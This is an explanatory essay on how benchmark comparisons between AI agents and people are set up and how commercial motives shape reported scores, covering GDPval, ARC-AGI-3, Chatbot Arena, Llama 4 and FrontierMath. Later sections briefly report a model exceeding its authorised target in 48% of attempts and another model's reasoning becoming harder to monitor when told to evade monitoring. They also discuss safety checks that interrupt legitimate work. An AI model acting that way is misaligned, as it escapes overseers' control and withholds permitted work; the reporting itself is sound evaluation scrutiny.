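*Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) tests doctors and AI models on 304 teaching cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Each starts with two or three sentences about a patient, then asks questions and orders tests. A separate language model holds the full case file and reveals only what the request covers. If the file lacks a test result, this model makes up a plausible one. Another model marks the final diagnosis, which counts as correct if it would lead to largely the same treatment as the true one.

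Microsoft's MAI-DxO is a harness in which one language model plays a panel of five doctors, including one who challenges the leading diagnosis and another who watches the cost.

| | Correct diagnoses | Average cost of visits and tests per case |
|---|---|---|
| 21 doctors | 19.9% | $2,963 |
| OpenAI's o3 with minimal instructions | 78.6% | $7,850 |
| MAI-DxO with o3, on a budget | 79.9% | $2,396 |
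| MAI-DxO with o3, several panels combined | 85.5% | $7,184 |

The doctors saw only the 56 newest cases, while the AI figures cover all 304. This doesn't explain the gap, because the AI systems tended to do better on those 56 than on the full set. The harness doesn't explain much of the gap either, since it added at most 7 points to o3's accuracy. Its main benefit was lower cost.

Seventeen of the doctors worked in primary care and four were hospital generalists, with a median of 12 years' experience. In practice, they might refer patients like these to a specialist. Nori and colleagues acknowledge this and ask whether a system with such broad knowledge should be compared with one doctor or a whole hospital team.

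Microsoft barred the doctors from using search engines, language models and other online medical sources. The journal's cases are online, so a search could have turned up the answer. Some search engines also show AI-written summaries, so the doctors' scores would have included help from AI. Both are good reasons for the ban, and o3 had no search tool under its basic instructions either. But the ban hinders a doctor more than a model already trained on a great deal of medical text. Microsoft could have given the doctors an offline library of textbooks and guidelines without exposing the answers.

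The doctors had no time limit, but Microsoft asked them to complete as many cases as they could. They averaged 36 cases each and 11.8 minutes per case. The 19.9% is therefore a reasonable estimate of how often a generalist can diagnose these cases correctly from memory in about 12 minutes, but a poor estimate of how often a hospital with specialists and more time would correctly diagnose patients with these diseases.

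The test included no healthy patients, so it couldn't measure how often MAI-DxO would find a disease that isn't there. Nori and colleagues say their results don't yet establish that the system works in clinical practice, and no trial in a clinic seems to have followed by late 2026. *Diagnosing Before the Answer* (2026) describes a benchmark closer to routine medicine, though it still doesn't test agents on live patients. It replays the records of real emergency patients with chest pain and counts how often an agent misses something dangerous.

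### The choice of doctors and their tools

Whether an AI system appears better or worse than doctors can depend on which doctors it is compared with. *Complementary Human-AI Clinical Reasoning in Ophthalmology* (2025) reports that AMIE, Google's medical AI system, put the right diagnosis first in 83% of eye cases. Consultants, the most senior doctors, also scored 83%, while fellows scored 78% and residents, the most junior, scored 90%. The residents' lead is surprising, but chance may explain much of the pattern, since the margin of error for each group of doctors is between 5 and 8 points either way. The paper fairly describes AMIE's performance as comparable to the doctors', but a summary that mentioned only the fellows would have made AMIE look better than doctors.

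Clinicians and AI systems can have unequal tools even when they see the same patient records. In *A Specialized Large Language Model for Clinical Reasoning and Diagnosis* (2025), nine clinicians and an AI system diagnosed 110 cases of rare diseases. The clinicians could not consult references, while the AI system included GraphRAG, a component that retrieves relevant medical knowledge. Few doctors know much about a rare disease from memory, so this rule probably made their diagnoses much less accurate.

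*A specialized reasoning large language model for accelerating rare disease diagnosis* (2026) describes a fairer design. Each doctor first diagnosed five cases unaided, then reconsidered them with either the internet alone or the internet and an AI model called RaDaR. The difference between the two groups shows how much the AI helps doctors who can already look things up, which a hospital needs to know before buying it. The analysis left out doctors who didn't finish, which could bias the result if having the AI affected who dropped out.

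### Blind judging in GDPval

OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) compares agents with people doing jobs from their own occupation. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience created tasks based on their work, each with a finished human version. For the 220 tasks used for the main results, the human work took 404 minutes on average. Other experts in the same occupation then ranked the human and AI versions without being told which was which, spending over an hour on each comparison.

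The usual headline figure is

win-or-tie rate = (AI wins + ties) ÷ all comparisons.

Claude Opus 4.1 had the highest win-or-tie rate in the original study, at 47.6%. A model as good as the experts would score above 50%, because both sides get full credit for every tie. If 20% of comparisons were ties, the model and the experts would each win 40% and have a win-or-tie rate of 60%.

A win-or-tie rate can also hide differences between models. Brand and Burnham report that GPT-5.2 Pro won 60% of its comparisons and tied 14%, while GPT-5.2 at very high reasoning effort won 50% and tied 21%. Their win-or-tie rates are close, at 74% and 71%, but if a tie counts as half a win, the scores are 67% and 60.5%. On that measure, 50% does mean equality, so both models were ahead of the human work.

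The judging was not perfectly blind, because OpenAI's models often used dashes and Grok occasionally referred to itself by name. The experts agreed with one another only 71% of the time. When new experts reviewed work that had lost for GPT-5, about 23% of their ratings favored GPT-5's version, another 29% rated it bad or catastrophic, and most of the rest rated it acceptable but weaker than the human version. AI work that loses in GDPval is therefore often usable, and AI work that wins may still need changes before a client would accept it, since a win shows only that the expert preferred it.

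GDPval's instructions help the agent by supplying the full context of each task. Patwardhan and colleagues also tested shorter instructions, which averaged 42% of the original length and left out details such as where to find particular data. GPT-5 did worse with these, mainly because it struggled to work out the missing context.

The choice of what to time matters just as much. GPT-5 finished tasks about 90 times as fast as the experts, but that figure leaves out the time for checking and redoing its work. Patwardhan and colleagues add both, as in the example of the clerk's invoices:

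expected time = model's time + review time + (1 − win rate) × expert's time.

With GPT-5's win rate of 39% and a review time of 109 minutes, the total is 4.5 + 109 + (0.61 × 404) ≈ 360 minutes, which saves the expert only about 11% of the original 404 minutes. But the formula puts the model at a disadvantage, because it assumes that the expert starts from scratch after every failure, and it doesn't include time for reviewing the human's work.

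### GDPval scores since April 2026

OpenAI's most recent published win-or-tie rates seem to be those in *Introducing GPT-5.5* (April 2026): 84.9% for GPT-5.5, 80.3% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 67.3% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. In July, the results table in OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026) instead used GDPval-AA v2, a version of GDPval run by the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis. OpenAI's launch tables for GPT-6 Astra in September included neither version.

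GDPval-AA gives models Elo ratings, and the gap between two ratings predicts how often one model will beat the other. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that Astra rated about 45 points below its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. By the usual Elo formula, Sol would get about 56% of the points in matches between the two, counting a tie as half a point. Astra took 24 turns per task and Sol took 45, so Astra may have stopped working too soon.

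These ratings are difficult to compare with human performance. According to the systems-analysis.ru reference page *GDPval-AA v2*, that version set human expert work at roughly 1,000 points. GPT-5.5's rating of 1,494 would then predict that it wins about 94% of the match points against an expert. OpenAI reported only 84.9%, even counting every tie as a full win. The two tests used different harnesses and judging methods. The Elo ratings also come from matches between models, so a small error in the human reference point could affect every comparison with people.

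In the current version of GDPval-AA, 2.1, a panel of judges compares models' work on 220 tasks, which each model attempts once, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. The benchmark sets its scale by giving DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 1,600 points. Claude Opus 5.5 leads with 1,866 in Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark*. That rating shows how Opus 5.5 compares with other models, but not whether it does better work than a professional.

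### Two human baselines for ARC-AGI-3

For each level of its puzzle games, ARC Prize ranks the people who finished by how many actions they took and uses the median as its human baseline. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper scores an agent as

level score = (median finisher's actions ÷ agent's actions)²,

with a cap of 115% for a level and 100% for a game. An agent that needs twice as many actions as the median finisher therefore scores 25%. Unfinished levels score zero, and later levels count for more.

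People who don't finish a level have no effect on its baseline. Suppose four out of ten people finish a level, in 20, 30, 40 and 60 actions. With an even number of finishers, ARC Prize takes the slower of the middle two, so the baseline is 40. An agent that finishes in 80 actions scores 25%. By the same formula, the ten people, including the six who didn't finish, would average about 37%.

ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* reports that people completed 145 of 342 attempts at the 25 public games, or 42%. OpenAI estimates from the gameplay logs that the average tester scored 48%, including partial credit for unfinished games.

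GPT-5.6 Sol scored 38.3% on the same games in OpenAI's harness. That is far below the 100% that represents the median finisher, but about four fifths of the average tester's score. A score of 100% is also a demanding standard for any one person, who would have to finish every game at the median finisher's pace. In two of the public games, only two people finished.

ARC Prize bases its claim that humans can solve 100% of the games on a rule that accepted a game if at least two of about ten testers completed it. A game that each person has a one in five chance of completing would be accepted about 62% of the time. The original ARC puzzles also show a gap between what at least one person in a group can solve and what people solve on average. *H-ARC* (2024) found that people averaged 64.2% on the public evaluation set, even though 790 of all 800 public puzzles were each solved by at least one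 person within three attempts.

momom2, in *momom2's Shortform*, a post on an online forum, calls the launch claim of "100% human-solvable, <1% AI solved" basically p-hacking, which means choosing an analysis to get the desired result. The objection to counting only finishers is reasonable. But models that scored below 1% were far behind the average tester too, so the choice of baseline didn't create the gap. It matters more for a model like Sol. Astra passes either standard: in the provider harness at maximum effort, it used fewer actions than the median finisher on 96% of levels, according to ARC Prize.

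Other game benchmarks include weaker players in the human baseline. For each game in the AI GameStore benchmark, *VISTA* (2026) uses the median score of everyone who played it. ARC Prize originally used the second-best player on each level, but changed to the median finisher because one lucky run could set the standard.

### Pay, patience and the cost of a move

ARC Prize's testers earned $115 to $140 for a 90-minute session, plus $5 for each game they completed. They had one attempt of up to 30 minutes at each game. Half of the unsuccessful attempts lasted less than 5.9 minutes, so many people gave up long before the limit. Giving up early could have been a sensible way to earn more, since an easier game paid the same $5. ARC Prize excluded people who rushed through the games with little effort, but the remaining testers might still have done better if they had been paid to persist.

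The bonus also gave people no reason to limit their actions. Pressing a key is usually the quickest way to find out what it does, but every press counts against the player. An agent can instead reason without adding to its action count. It also has a written record of the game, whereas the human testers had no scratch pad.

Cost doesn't affect the score either. A human attempt costs about $13 before bonuses, according to ARC Prize. Astra's run at maximum effort in the provider harness cost $17,332 for 55 games, or about $315 per game. Someone who wanted these games solved might therefore prefer to hire people, even though Astra makes better use of each move.

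### Conditions that put the agent at a disadvantage

GDPval, like METR's maintainer study, gives the agent one submission and no feedback, so the agent can lose the comparison over a misunderstanding that a client could clear up in minutes.

An agent may also lose because nobody has told it how to check its work. Patwardhan and colleagues gave GPT-5 a general prompt that told it, for example, to convert documents to images and look for formatting errors. They also improved its harness and had it produce four versions, then had another copy of GPT-5 pick the best. The prompt alone raised its win rate by 5 percentage points. An employer would give a new employee similar guidance, so it is reasonable to include it in a test of what the agent can do at work.

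Cut-offs can lower agents' scores too, though not always by much. ARC Prize stops an agent once it has used five times as many actions as the human baseline on a level. By then, the agent could score no more than 4% for finishing the level.

### What to report and what to keep equal

Many benchmark reports don't give readers enough information to judge whether a comparison between people and models is fair. *HumanVQA* (2026) examined reports on 101 benchmarks for models that interpret images. Only 49 included a human baseline, and just one of those stated a time limit for the people tested.

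*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of AI models' chemical and biological abilities, asks developers to state:

- how many people took part, what qualifications they had and how the evaluators recruited them;
- what resources they could use and under what conditions they worked;
- how they performed, and how their test differed from the AI's.

A developer that provides no human baseline should explain why one would be inappropriate or impractical. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared three developers' reports from spring 2025 with the standard. Each report included some of the recommended details about its evaluations, but coverage was inconsistent, and a few details were missing from all three.

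Good reporting exposes an unfair comparison but doesn't repair it. For a test of whether an agent can do a job as well as people, a reasonable division would be:

| Part of the test | Keep equal | Let differ, as in real use |
|---|---|---|
| Task | The same cases, starting information and chance to ask questions | What each side already knows |
| Tools | No access to the answers | References and colleagues for people; code and saved notes for agents |
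| Time | The same deadline | Working time and cost, reported for both |
| Attempts | The same number of submissions, with the same feedback | Private drafts and checks |
| Scoring | The same blind graders, with unfinished work counted for both | Nothing |
| People | A real incentive to do well | Whoever would otherwise do the job, including specialists or a team |

Equal tools make sense for a narrower question, such as how well a doctor and a model each reason without help, and Microsoft's restriction suits that question. To find out whether MAI-DxO would help patients, researchers would have to compare doctors who use it with doctors who have their usual references and colleagues, on ordinary patients as well as the rare cases published in medical journals.

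## How do commercial motives enter a reported result?

Developers use benchmark scores to win customers, investors, press coverage and staff, and they often choose how their own systems are tested. This can bias a result without anyone lying. Even if every number in a launch announcement is correct, the developer's choice of which numbers to report can make the new model look better than it is.

*Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025) describes benchmarks as central to the marketing of new AI tools, and mentions an estimate that OpenAI spent hundreds of thousands of dollars on computing to get good scores. Rankings matter too, such as those on Chatbot Arena, a public website where visitors compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. In *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena*, the programmer and blogger Willison (2025) wrote that people were judging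 billions of dollars of investment by the site's scores. This is his impression rather than a measurement, but Bansal and Maini (2025), in *Peeking Behind Closed Doors*, also point to public boasting about leads of 5 to 20 points, which are small on the site's scale.

### From a motive to a number

The simplest way for a developer to improve the results table it publishes at a model's launch is to choose which benchmarks to include. Suppose two models are equally good, and each beats the other on 20 of 40 benchmarks. Each developer publishes a table of 15 benchmarks on which its own model wins. Both tables are accurate, and each shows its developer's model ahead on every benchmark listed.

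Launch announcements overlap so little that readers often can't check for this. In 2025, 11 leading developers highlighted 231 benchmarks in announcements of new models. Of these, 146 (63.2%) appeared in only one developer's announcements, and 89 appeared in the announcement of only one model. The most common, the mathematics competition AIME 2025, appeared in just under half of the announcements. Some of this variety is innocent, because developers have different specialities and 28% of the benchmarks were new that year. The count also excludes the longer technical documents that accompany many models, which can contain more results.

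Developers also put the same benchmark in different categories. LiveCodeBench was designed to test programming, but only about 54% of the announcements that used it presented it as a programming test. Others listed it under reasoning, and xAI moved it from "Coding" to "Cost-efficient Intelligence".

A company can go further and write the test itself. Of the people who wrote the benchmarks highlighted in 2025, 44% worked in industry and 39% in universities. The industry share was 64.5% for benchmarks released that year and highlighted by Western developers. Companies have good reasons to write tests, since they know what their customers ask for, and tasks they keep private can't leak into a rival's training data. But a company is most likely to see the need for a new test where it has been working to improve its model, and the new model is likely to do well there.

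Testers also rarely put equal effort into every system. Engineers will look for a bug when their own model scores badly, but they have little reason to when a rival's does. Such bugs can change a score substantially. After Artificial Analysis began accepting multiple-choice answers in the form "The best answer is A" in April 2025, its index score for Meta's Llama 4 Scout rose from 36 to 43, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025). Artificial Analysis had no competing model to promote, and a rival developer might never have found the fault.

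Some test settings give a model help that people don't get. According to Epoch AI's *Evaluating Grok 4's math capabilities*, xAI's launch charts included results with a Python tool for two competitions that people are meant to take by hand. xAI also graded a third competition itself, without much transparency. Epoch AI considered some of the charts misleading, but not enough to change its overall view of Grok 4.

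### The GPT-6 Astra launch table

OpenAI ended its September 2026 launch post for GPT-6 Astra with 40 rows of results comparing Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol and four rivals: Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash and three Claude models from Anthropic. Of the 160 cells for rivals' scores, 89 are empty. Thirteen rows have no rival score. Of the other 27, Astra leads in 21, ties in one and trails in five.

Readers can't tell from an empty cell in OpenAI's table whether the rival would have lost, won or declined to answer, so a blank doesn't prove that OpenAI hid a defeat. According to a footnote, Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 refuse most of the questions in three of the science benchmarks. Willison noted on launch day that Fable 5 had no published result on ARC-AGI-3, and testing a rival's model costs money. But Claude Opus 5 and the Google model are also missing from the three science rows, with no reason given in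 the footnote.

OpenAI labels eight of the rows as internal benchmarks. It also built the benchmark in a ninth row, which tests whether models can break into software through recently discovered vulnerabilities. Rivals have scores in only four of these nine rows, and Astra leads in all four. But a developer might need its own benchmark. Models may have seen older vulnerabilities in training, so OpenAI used ones from the previous three months in the ninth test.

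The footnotes disclose many choices about how OpenAI ran the tests, and some of them favour its rivals.

| Benchmark | Choice | Who probably benefits |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierCode | Astra got an extra instruction asking for clean code that a project could merge | Astra |
| HealthBench Professional | OpenAI ran the Claude models itself, with its own GPT-5.4 as the grader | Astra, if GPT-5.4 prefers writing like its own |
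| ExploitBench, June–August 2026 | A limit of 300 turns held Sol to 5.5%, though it reached 11.5% when it hit fewer limits | Astra, because its gain over Sol looks larger |
| ExploitGym | Astra and Sol had no six-hour time limit | OpenAI's models, though OpenAI says the effect was small |
| BenchCAD | The Claude scores include three modifications to the test, which Anthropic described in its own report | Probably Claude |
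| ScreenSpot-Pro and ExploitGym | The Fable scores come from Mythos, a version with fewer safeguards | Claude |

Most of these choices probably made little difference. Even with its extra instruction, Astra finished slightly behind Fable 5 on both versions of FrontierCode. The turn limit matters more. Astra scored 39% on the new ExploitBench, about seven times Sol's score in the table but only 3.4 times its score in the footnote. The ARC-AGI-3 row similarly exaggerates the improvement by comparing models in different harnesses.

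According to another footnote, the scores are "the maximum at any effort", and OpenAI's models ran in its research environment or through its developer interface, where output can differ slightly from ChatGPT's. Reporting only the maximum can hide the tradeoff between score and speed. On Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, which combines several benchmarks, Astra scores 57 at maximum effort, taking about 19 minutes per task, and 43 at low effort, taking about three minutes. A customer who needs quick answers will get performance closer to the lower score.

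OpenAI also included results that didn't help it. On the version of the Intelligence Index in the launch table, all three Claude models beat Astra. Fable 5.1 led with 65.7, while Astra scored 61.2, only 0.3 points more than Sol. Opus 5 and Fable 5 also beat Astra on Artificial Analysis's index of programming agents. If OpenAI had chosen rows only for their marketing value, it would have left these out.

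Six days later, Artificial Analysis reported that Astra had caught up with Fable 5.1 on both indices, at 40% of Fable's cost per task on one and 60% on the other. It put Astra six points ahead of Sol on the Intelligence Index. The scale seems to have changed, because Astra's top score is now 57 rather than 61.2. On this measure, Astra looked weaker in the launch table than it did a week later.

### The best of many equal attempts

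A developer can also gain by testing many versions and publishing the best score, even when no version is better than the others. Programming agents' scores typically vary from run to run with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, as Bjarnason and colleagues found. Suppose a developer tests *n* equally good variants once each. If the noise follows a normal distribution, the highest score is expected to be

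true score + σ × *m*(*n*),

where σ is the standard deviation and *m*(*n*) is the average maximum of *n* random draws from a standard normal distribution.

| Variants tested | *m*(*n*) | Expected excess if σ = 1.5 points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.8 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 1.7 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 2.3 |
| 27 | 2.00 | 3.0 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 3.4 |

The highest score from ten variants will be about 2.3 points too high on average. A rival that tests an equally good agent once will lose the comparison ten times out of eleven, because each of the eleven runs is equally likely to score highest. A fresh run of the winning variant would, on average, match its true score.

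In practice the variants differ in quality, so part of the winner's lead is real. Suppose their true scores have a standard deviation τ. Then the share of the winner's expected lead over the average variant that reflects real quality is

τ² ÷ (τ² + σ²).

If τ is 2 points and σ is 1.5, the best of ten variants is expected to score nearly 4 points above the average variant. About 2.5 of those points are real and about 1.4 are luck. Testing many variants is therefore a sensible way to find a good one, but the developer should test the winner again before publishing its score.

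### Private testing on Chatbot Arena

Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, argue that this kind of selection distorted Chatbot Arena's rankings. They combined data on about two million votes and 243 models, and found that some developers tested several anonymous variants on the site before choosing one to release. From January to March 2025, they counted 27 private variants from Meta and ten from Google on the main leaderboard, but none from academic labs. The Arena ranks chat models rather than agents, but the same selection can happen on any noisy test.

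To measure how much a developer gains by publishing only its better score, researchers submitted two identical copies of the model Aya-Vision-8B to a ranking site without telling its operators that the copies were the same. One scored 1,069 and the other 1,052, with four other models ranked between them. Two slightly different versions of a larger model scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models between them. In each case, publishing only the better score would have gained the developer several places.

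The paper also describes simulations with more variants, but its text is inconsistent about the results. In one place, testing ten variants adds about 100 points to the best score, and in another, testing 20 adds about 50.

LMArena replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the 100-point figure depended on a spread between variants that the researchers had picked arbitrarily. By its own analysis, the bias is about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and disappears as new votes come in. It also pointed out that the margins of error for the identical copies overlap, so their scores do not show a difference in quality.

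The figures differ so much because they are based on very different amounts of variation. By the formula above, a gain of 11 points from 50 variants implies a standard deviation of about 5 points. A gain of 50 points from 20 variants implies about 27, and a gain of 100 from ten implies about 65. LMArena's figure seems to include only luck, while the simulated variants could also differ in quality. LMArena regards finding the best variant as a benefit of the site, because a good benchmark should help people find the best model.

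LMArena is right that early luck affects a score less as votes accumulate. If a variant's first 2,000 votes put it 10 points too high and the next 2,000 are unbiased, the combined score will be only about 5 points too high. But launch-day headlines come before most of the new votes. LMArena promised to mark a score as provisional until 2,000 more votes had come in, but only if the developer had tested more than ten models in parallel. Willison wanted a footnote for every top-ranked model with the number of variants its developer had tried and all their scores.

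The two sides also disagree about access to private testing. Singh and colleagues describe it as an unstated policy that favoured a few companies. LMArena replied that its policy had been public since March 2024, that any developer could submit variants if there was capacity, and that larger labs submit more because they build more models. The critics had a commercial interest of their own, because several of them worked at Cohere, which sells AI models. They began the study after noticing that one of Cohere's models seemed to appear in fewer votes than its competitors. According to LMArena, Cohere itself tested nine unreleased models on the site in early 2025.

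Popular models also bring their developers more data. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI and Google together received about 40% of the data from LMArena, while 83 models with downloadable weights together received less than 30%. A single model from either company appeared in up to 34% of a day's votes, whereas no model from the small company Reka exceeded 3.3%. LMArena says that it shows the best models more often to improve visitors' experience. That is reasonable for a popular website, but it gives the leading companies more training data.

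When Singh and colleagues raised the share of Arena data in a model's fine-tuning from zero to 70%, its win rate on a related test, ArenaHard, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. LMArena objected that ArenaHard has only 500 fixed questions and uses an AI judge, so the result may not apply to human votes. The fine-tuning did little for other tasks, which suggests that the model had learned what the test rewards rather than improving in general.

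### Llama 4

Meta's release of Llama 4 in April 2025 shows how a developer can gain by choosing a model version that suits a test's judges. In the launch announcement, which Willison reproduces, Meta said an "experimental chat version" of its Maverick model scored 1,417 on the Arena. That version ranked second on the site. The Decoder reported that the downloadable standard version ranked 32nd when LMArena tested it.

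The experimental version wrote longer answers with more formatting and many emoticons, which voters apparently liked. When LMArena adjusted for style, this version fell from second to fifth place. The fall to 32nd exaggerates the difference in scores, because many models on the list were nearly tied. Still, new votes would not have corrected the problem, because the experimental version had won votes partly through its style and was not the model that people could download.

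LMArena said Meta should have made clear that it had customised the model to please voters. However, the site's rules did not specifically forbid customised versions, and Meta had put "Experimental" in the model's name, according to heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark*. Ahmad Al-Dahle, Meta's head of generative AI, denied that the company had trained on test sets and said early technical problems had caused the varying quality that users saw.

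Yann LeCun, then leaving his post as Meta's chief AI scientist, later told the *Financial Times* that the results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks. The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do* summarises the interview. LeCun was starting his own company, considered language models a dead end, and said he had had almost nothing to do with Meta's since the first Llama. But his remarks fit what Meta had disclosed about the Arena.

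According to LeCun, Mark Zuckerberg lost confidence in everyone involved and sidelined the whole generative AI organisation, and many people left. An inflated score can therefore harm a developer if outsiders find out. The risk is much smaller for a company that doesn't release its models' weights, because outsiders can't run the models themselves and have to trust the company about which version they are testing.

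### Who paid for FrontierMath

Benchmark makers have commercial relationships too. FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems from Epoch AI. According to the forum post *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems didn't know about OpenAI's involvement and expected the questions and answers to stay fully private.

Epoch AI acknowledged in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* that OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and owned them. OpenAI could see all the problems and their solutions, except the solutions to 50 that Epoch was preparing to hold back. Epoch needed OpenAI's permission to name it as the funder, and got it only shortly before OpenAI announced its model o3 in December 2024. But the contract did not prevent Epoch from telling contributors that an AI company was paying, and Epoch admitted it should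 have been more open with them.

OpenAI agreed verbally not to train on the problems and has denied using them to guide the development of o1 or o3. A company can benefit from a benchmark without training on it, for example by using it to choose between versions of a model, and no other developer had the same opportunity.

Epoch has since compared scores on the problems that OpenAI can see with scores on those Epoch held back. If access had helped a lot, OpenAI's models should do better on the visible problems. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that GPT-5.4 Pro solved 52% of the main problems whose solutions OpenAI has and 42% of the others. On Tier 4, the hardest set, it solved only 25% of the visible problems but 55% of the held-back ones. Neither difference was statistically significant. Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* reports a similar pattern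 for the earlier GPT-5.2 Pro, which solved 18% of the visible Tier 4 problems and 50% of the rest.

The Tier 4 results make a large advantage from access unlikely, but they can't rule out a modest one. The held-back problems may be easier, which could hide an advantage. The samples are also small. On the main set, the 10-point difference has a margin of error of roughly 15 points, so the true difference could range from about 25 points in favour of the visible problems to 5 points against them.

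In June 2026 Epoch AI released a new version of its FrontierMath Tier 4 benchmark after finding errors in 42% of the problems. *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* still discloses OpenAI's funding and its exclusive access to some of the problems. OpenAI also paid for an audit of the data that year. Correcting a wrong answer key helps the best models most, because they are the most likely to have found the right answer, but a fair test should give them credit for it.

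Epoch AI's *Funders* lists paid work for OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Anthropic, though most of Epoch's money comes from grants and donations, including $22.7 million from the grant-maker Coefficient Giving in October 2026. Epoch also invests part of its funds in AI and semiconductor stocks. When choosing projects, it considers whether it will have full editorial independence. It criticised the Grok 4 charts in the same year that xAI was a client, which counts in its favour.

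Evaluators can get early access and publicity from developers, as well as money. OpenAI gave Epoch access to GPT-5.4 before its release, which let Epoch publish new results early. OpenAI's launch post for Astra quotes people from Epoch and ARC Prize, which brings both organisations attention. An evaluator that depends on such access has some reason to stay on good terms with a developer, even if nobody asks it to change a result.

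### Companies that sell data and rank models

Some companies sell training data to developers and also rank the developers' models. Bansal and Maini give the example of Scale AI, which runs the SEAL rankings and has listed OpenAI and Cohere as customers. Scale AI keeps its test questions private and employs expert graders, which makes it harder for developers to train on the test. But a company in this position has a financial reason to design tests that suit its customers' models. The same experts might also write the training data and grade the results.

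Bansal and Maini simulated this overlap using two language models in place of two companies' experts. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which had almost equal ratings on Chatbot Arena at the time, each answered 10,000 instructions. The researchers trained one copy of a smaller model on GPT-4o's answers and another on Claude's. Both copies then answered 805 new questions, and GPT-4o and Claude each judged the results.

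| Judge | Preferred the copy trained on GPT-4o's answers | Preferred the copy trained on Claude's answers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 50.7% | 49.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 39.1% | 60.9% |

When the researchers converted these votes into Elo ratings, the copy trained on GPT-4o's answers was 7 points ahead when GPT-4o judged and 81 points behind when Claude judged. The training data contained nothing from the test, so shared preferences alone could change which model came first.

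The size of the effect may be very different with real experts. Language models tend to favour their own writing, and each model in the experiment was the only teacher for one of the copies. A data company, by contrast, employs many people with different tastes. Bansal and Maini also say they do not see this effect in the SEAL rankings. Their experiment is evidence of a risk, and they recommend that evaluators disclose their financial ties to developers.

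Meta, which develops AI models, now also owns part of Scale AI, a company that ranks them. Meta hired Scale AI's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, in June 2025 as part of a $14 billion deal. Particle.news' *Yann LeCun Says Meta "Fudged" Llama 4 Benchmarks* puts Meta's stake in the company at 49%.

Other commercial interests favour low scores. If the best agents fail a benchmark, a data company can use the result to show developers that they need more expert data. Scale AI helped to create the Remote Labor Index, on which the first agents nearly always failed, and Mercor deliberately chose hard tasks for OWE-Bench. Both benchmarks may be sound, and developers need hard tests to measure progress. But a company that sells data has little reason to publicise a benchmark showing that its customers no longer need data. A nonprofit may also attract less attention once models have solved its benchmark.

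### When a developer benefits from a low score

On tests of dangerous capabilities, the usual incentive to score high can reverse. A developer whose model shows little ability to attack computer systems can release it sooner and with fewer restrictions. A developer might therefore benefit from a clumsy prompt, a small budget or a model that refuses to answer, all of which would be obvious mistakes in a test meant for marketing. Test settings can also easily lower a score by accident, as when the 300-turn limit in OpenAI's new ExploitBench roughly halved Sol's measured ability to exploit software vulnerabilities.

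OpenAI's treatment of Astra is a counter-example. OpenAI tested the model without its production safeguards and removed the time limit on ExploitGym to better measure what it could do. It also commissioned expert assessments, in which Astra broke into well-protected browsers through previously unknown vulnerabilities. OpenAI then rated the model at the Critical threshold for cybersecurity in its Preparedness Framework, the company's own rules for handling dangerous capabilities.

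That rating led to restrictions that made Astra less useful at launch. The model refused advanced security tasks such as writing proof-of-concept exploits, and OpenAI warned that its extra safety checks would sometimes interrupt legitimate work. But OpenAI also planned to offer less restricted access to defenders, who want a model that is good at finding vulnerabilities. A high cybersecurity score indicates risk but also helps market the model, so the rating is only partly evidence that OpenAI reported against its own interest.

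Tests of misbehaviour leave less room for this double benefit, because few customers want an agent that exceeds its instructions. On a new test of difficult or impossible tasks, OpenAI reported that Sol went beyond its authorised target in 48% of attempts and Astra in 0%. OpenAI designed the test after a real incident and ran both models without production safeguards, so it had not chosen an easy test for Sol. Still, OpenAI produced the 0% result itself and used it as part of the basis for describing Astra as its most aligned model, and the table gives no rival's score for that test.

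Selecting the best of many versions can also make misbehaviour look rarer than it is. Suppose a developer has ten candidate versions of a model, each of which misbehaves in 5% of cases, and tests each version 200 times. The lowest of the ten measured rates will average about 2.8%. If the developer releases that version and publishes its measured rate, users will see misbehaviour at almost twice the published rate.

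OpenAI's report on Astra's written reasoning is a clearer case of a developer publishing an unwelcome finding with no obvious sales value. Developers read a model's reasoning to detect bad intentions or unsafe plans. OpenAI found that Astra's reasoning was harder to monitor than Sol's in tests where Astra was explicitly asked to evade such monitoring. It reported this in the same launch post where it called Astra its most aligned model.

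## Does it matter who pays for the study?

Cases such as Llama 4 show that a developer can publish a flattering result, but not how often developers do so. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) describes widespread intentional misconduct in AI benchmarks as hard, if not impossible, to prove. It is easier to look for a funding effect, a statistical link between who pays for a study and how favourable the result is, because researchers can measure it without showing that anyone cheated. Researchers have found funding effects many times in medicine, but nobody seems to have measured them for AI agents.

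### Trials of drugs and medical devices

In 2017 Andreas Lundh and four colleagues reviewed 75 papers that compared company-sponsored medical studies with other studies. Their Cochrane review, *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, found that sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely to report that the product worked (relative risk, 95% confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37). At that ratio, if 50% of the other studies were favourable, about 64% of the sponsored studies would be.

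Sponsored studies were also 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion, and their conclusions matched their results less often. Part of the effect therefore seems to come from how authors describe their findings.

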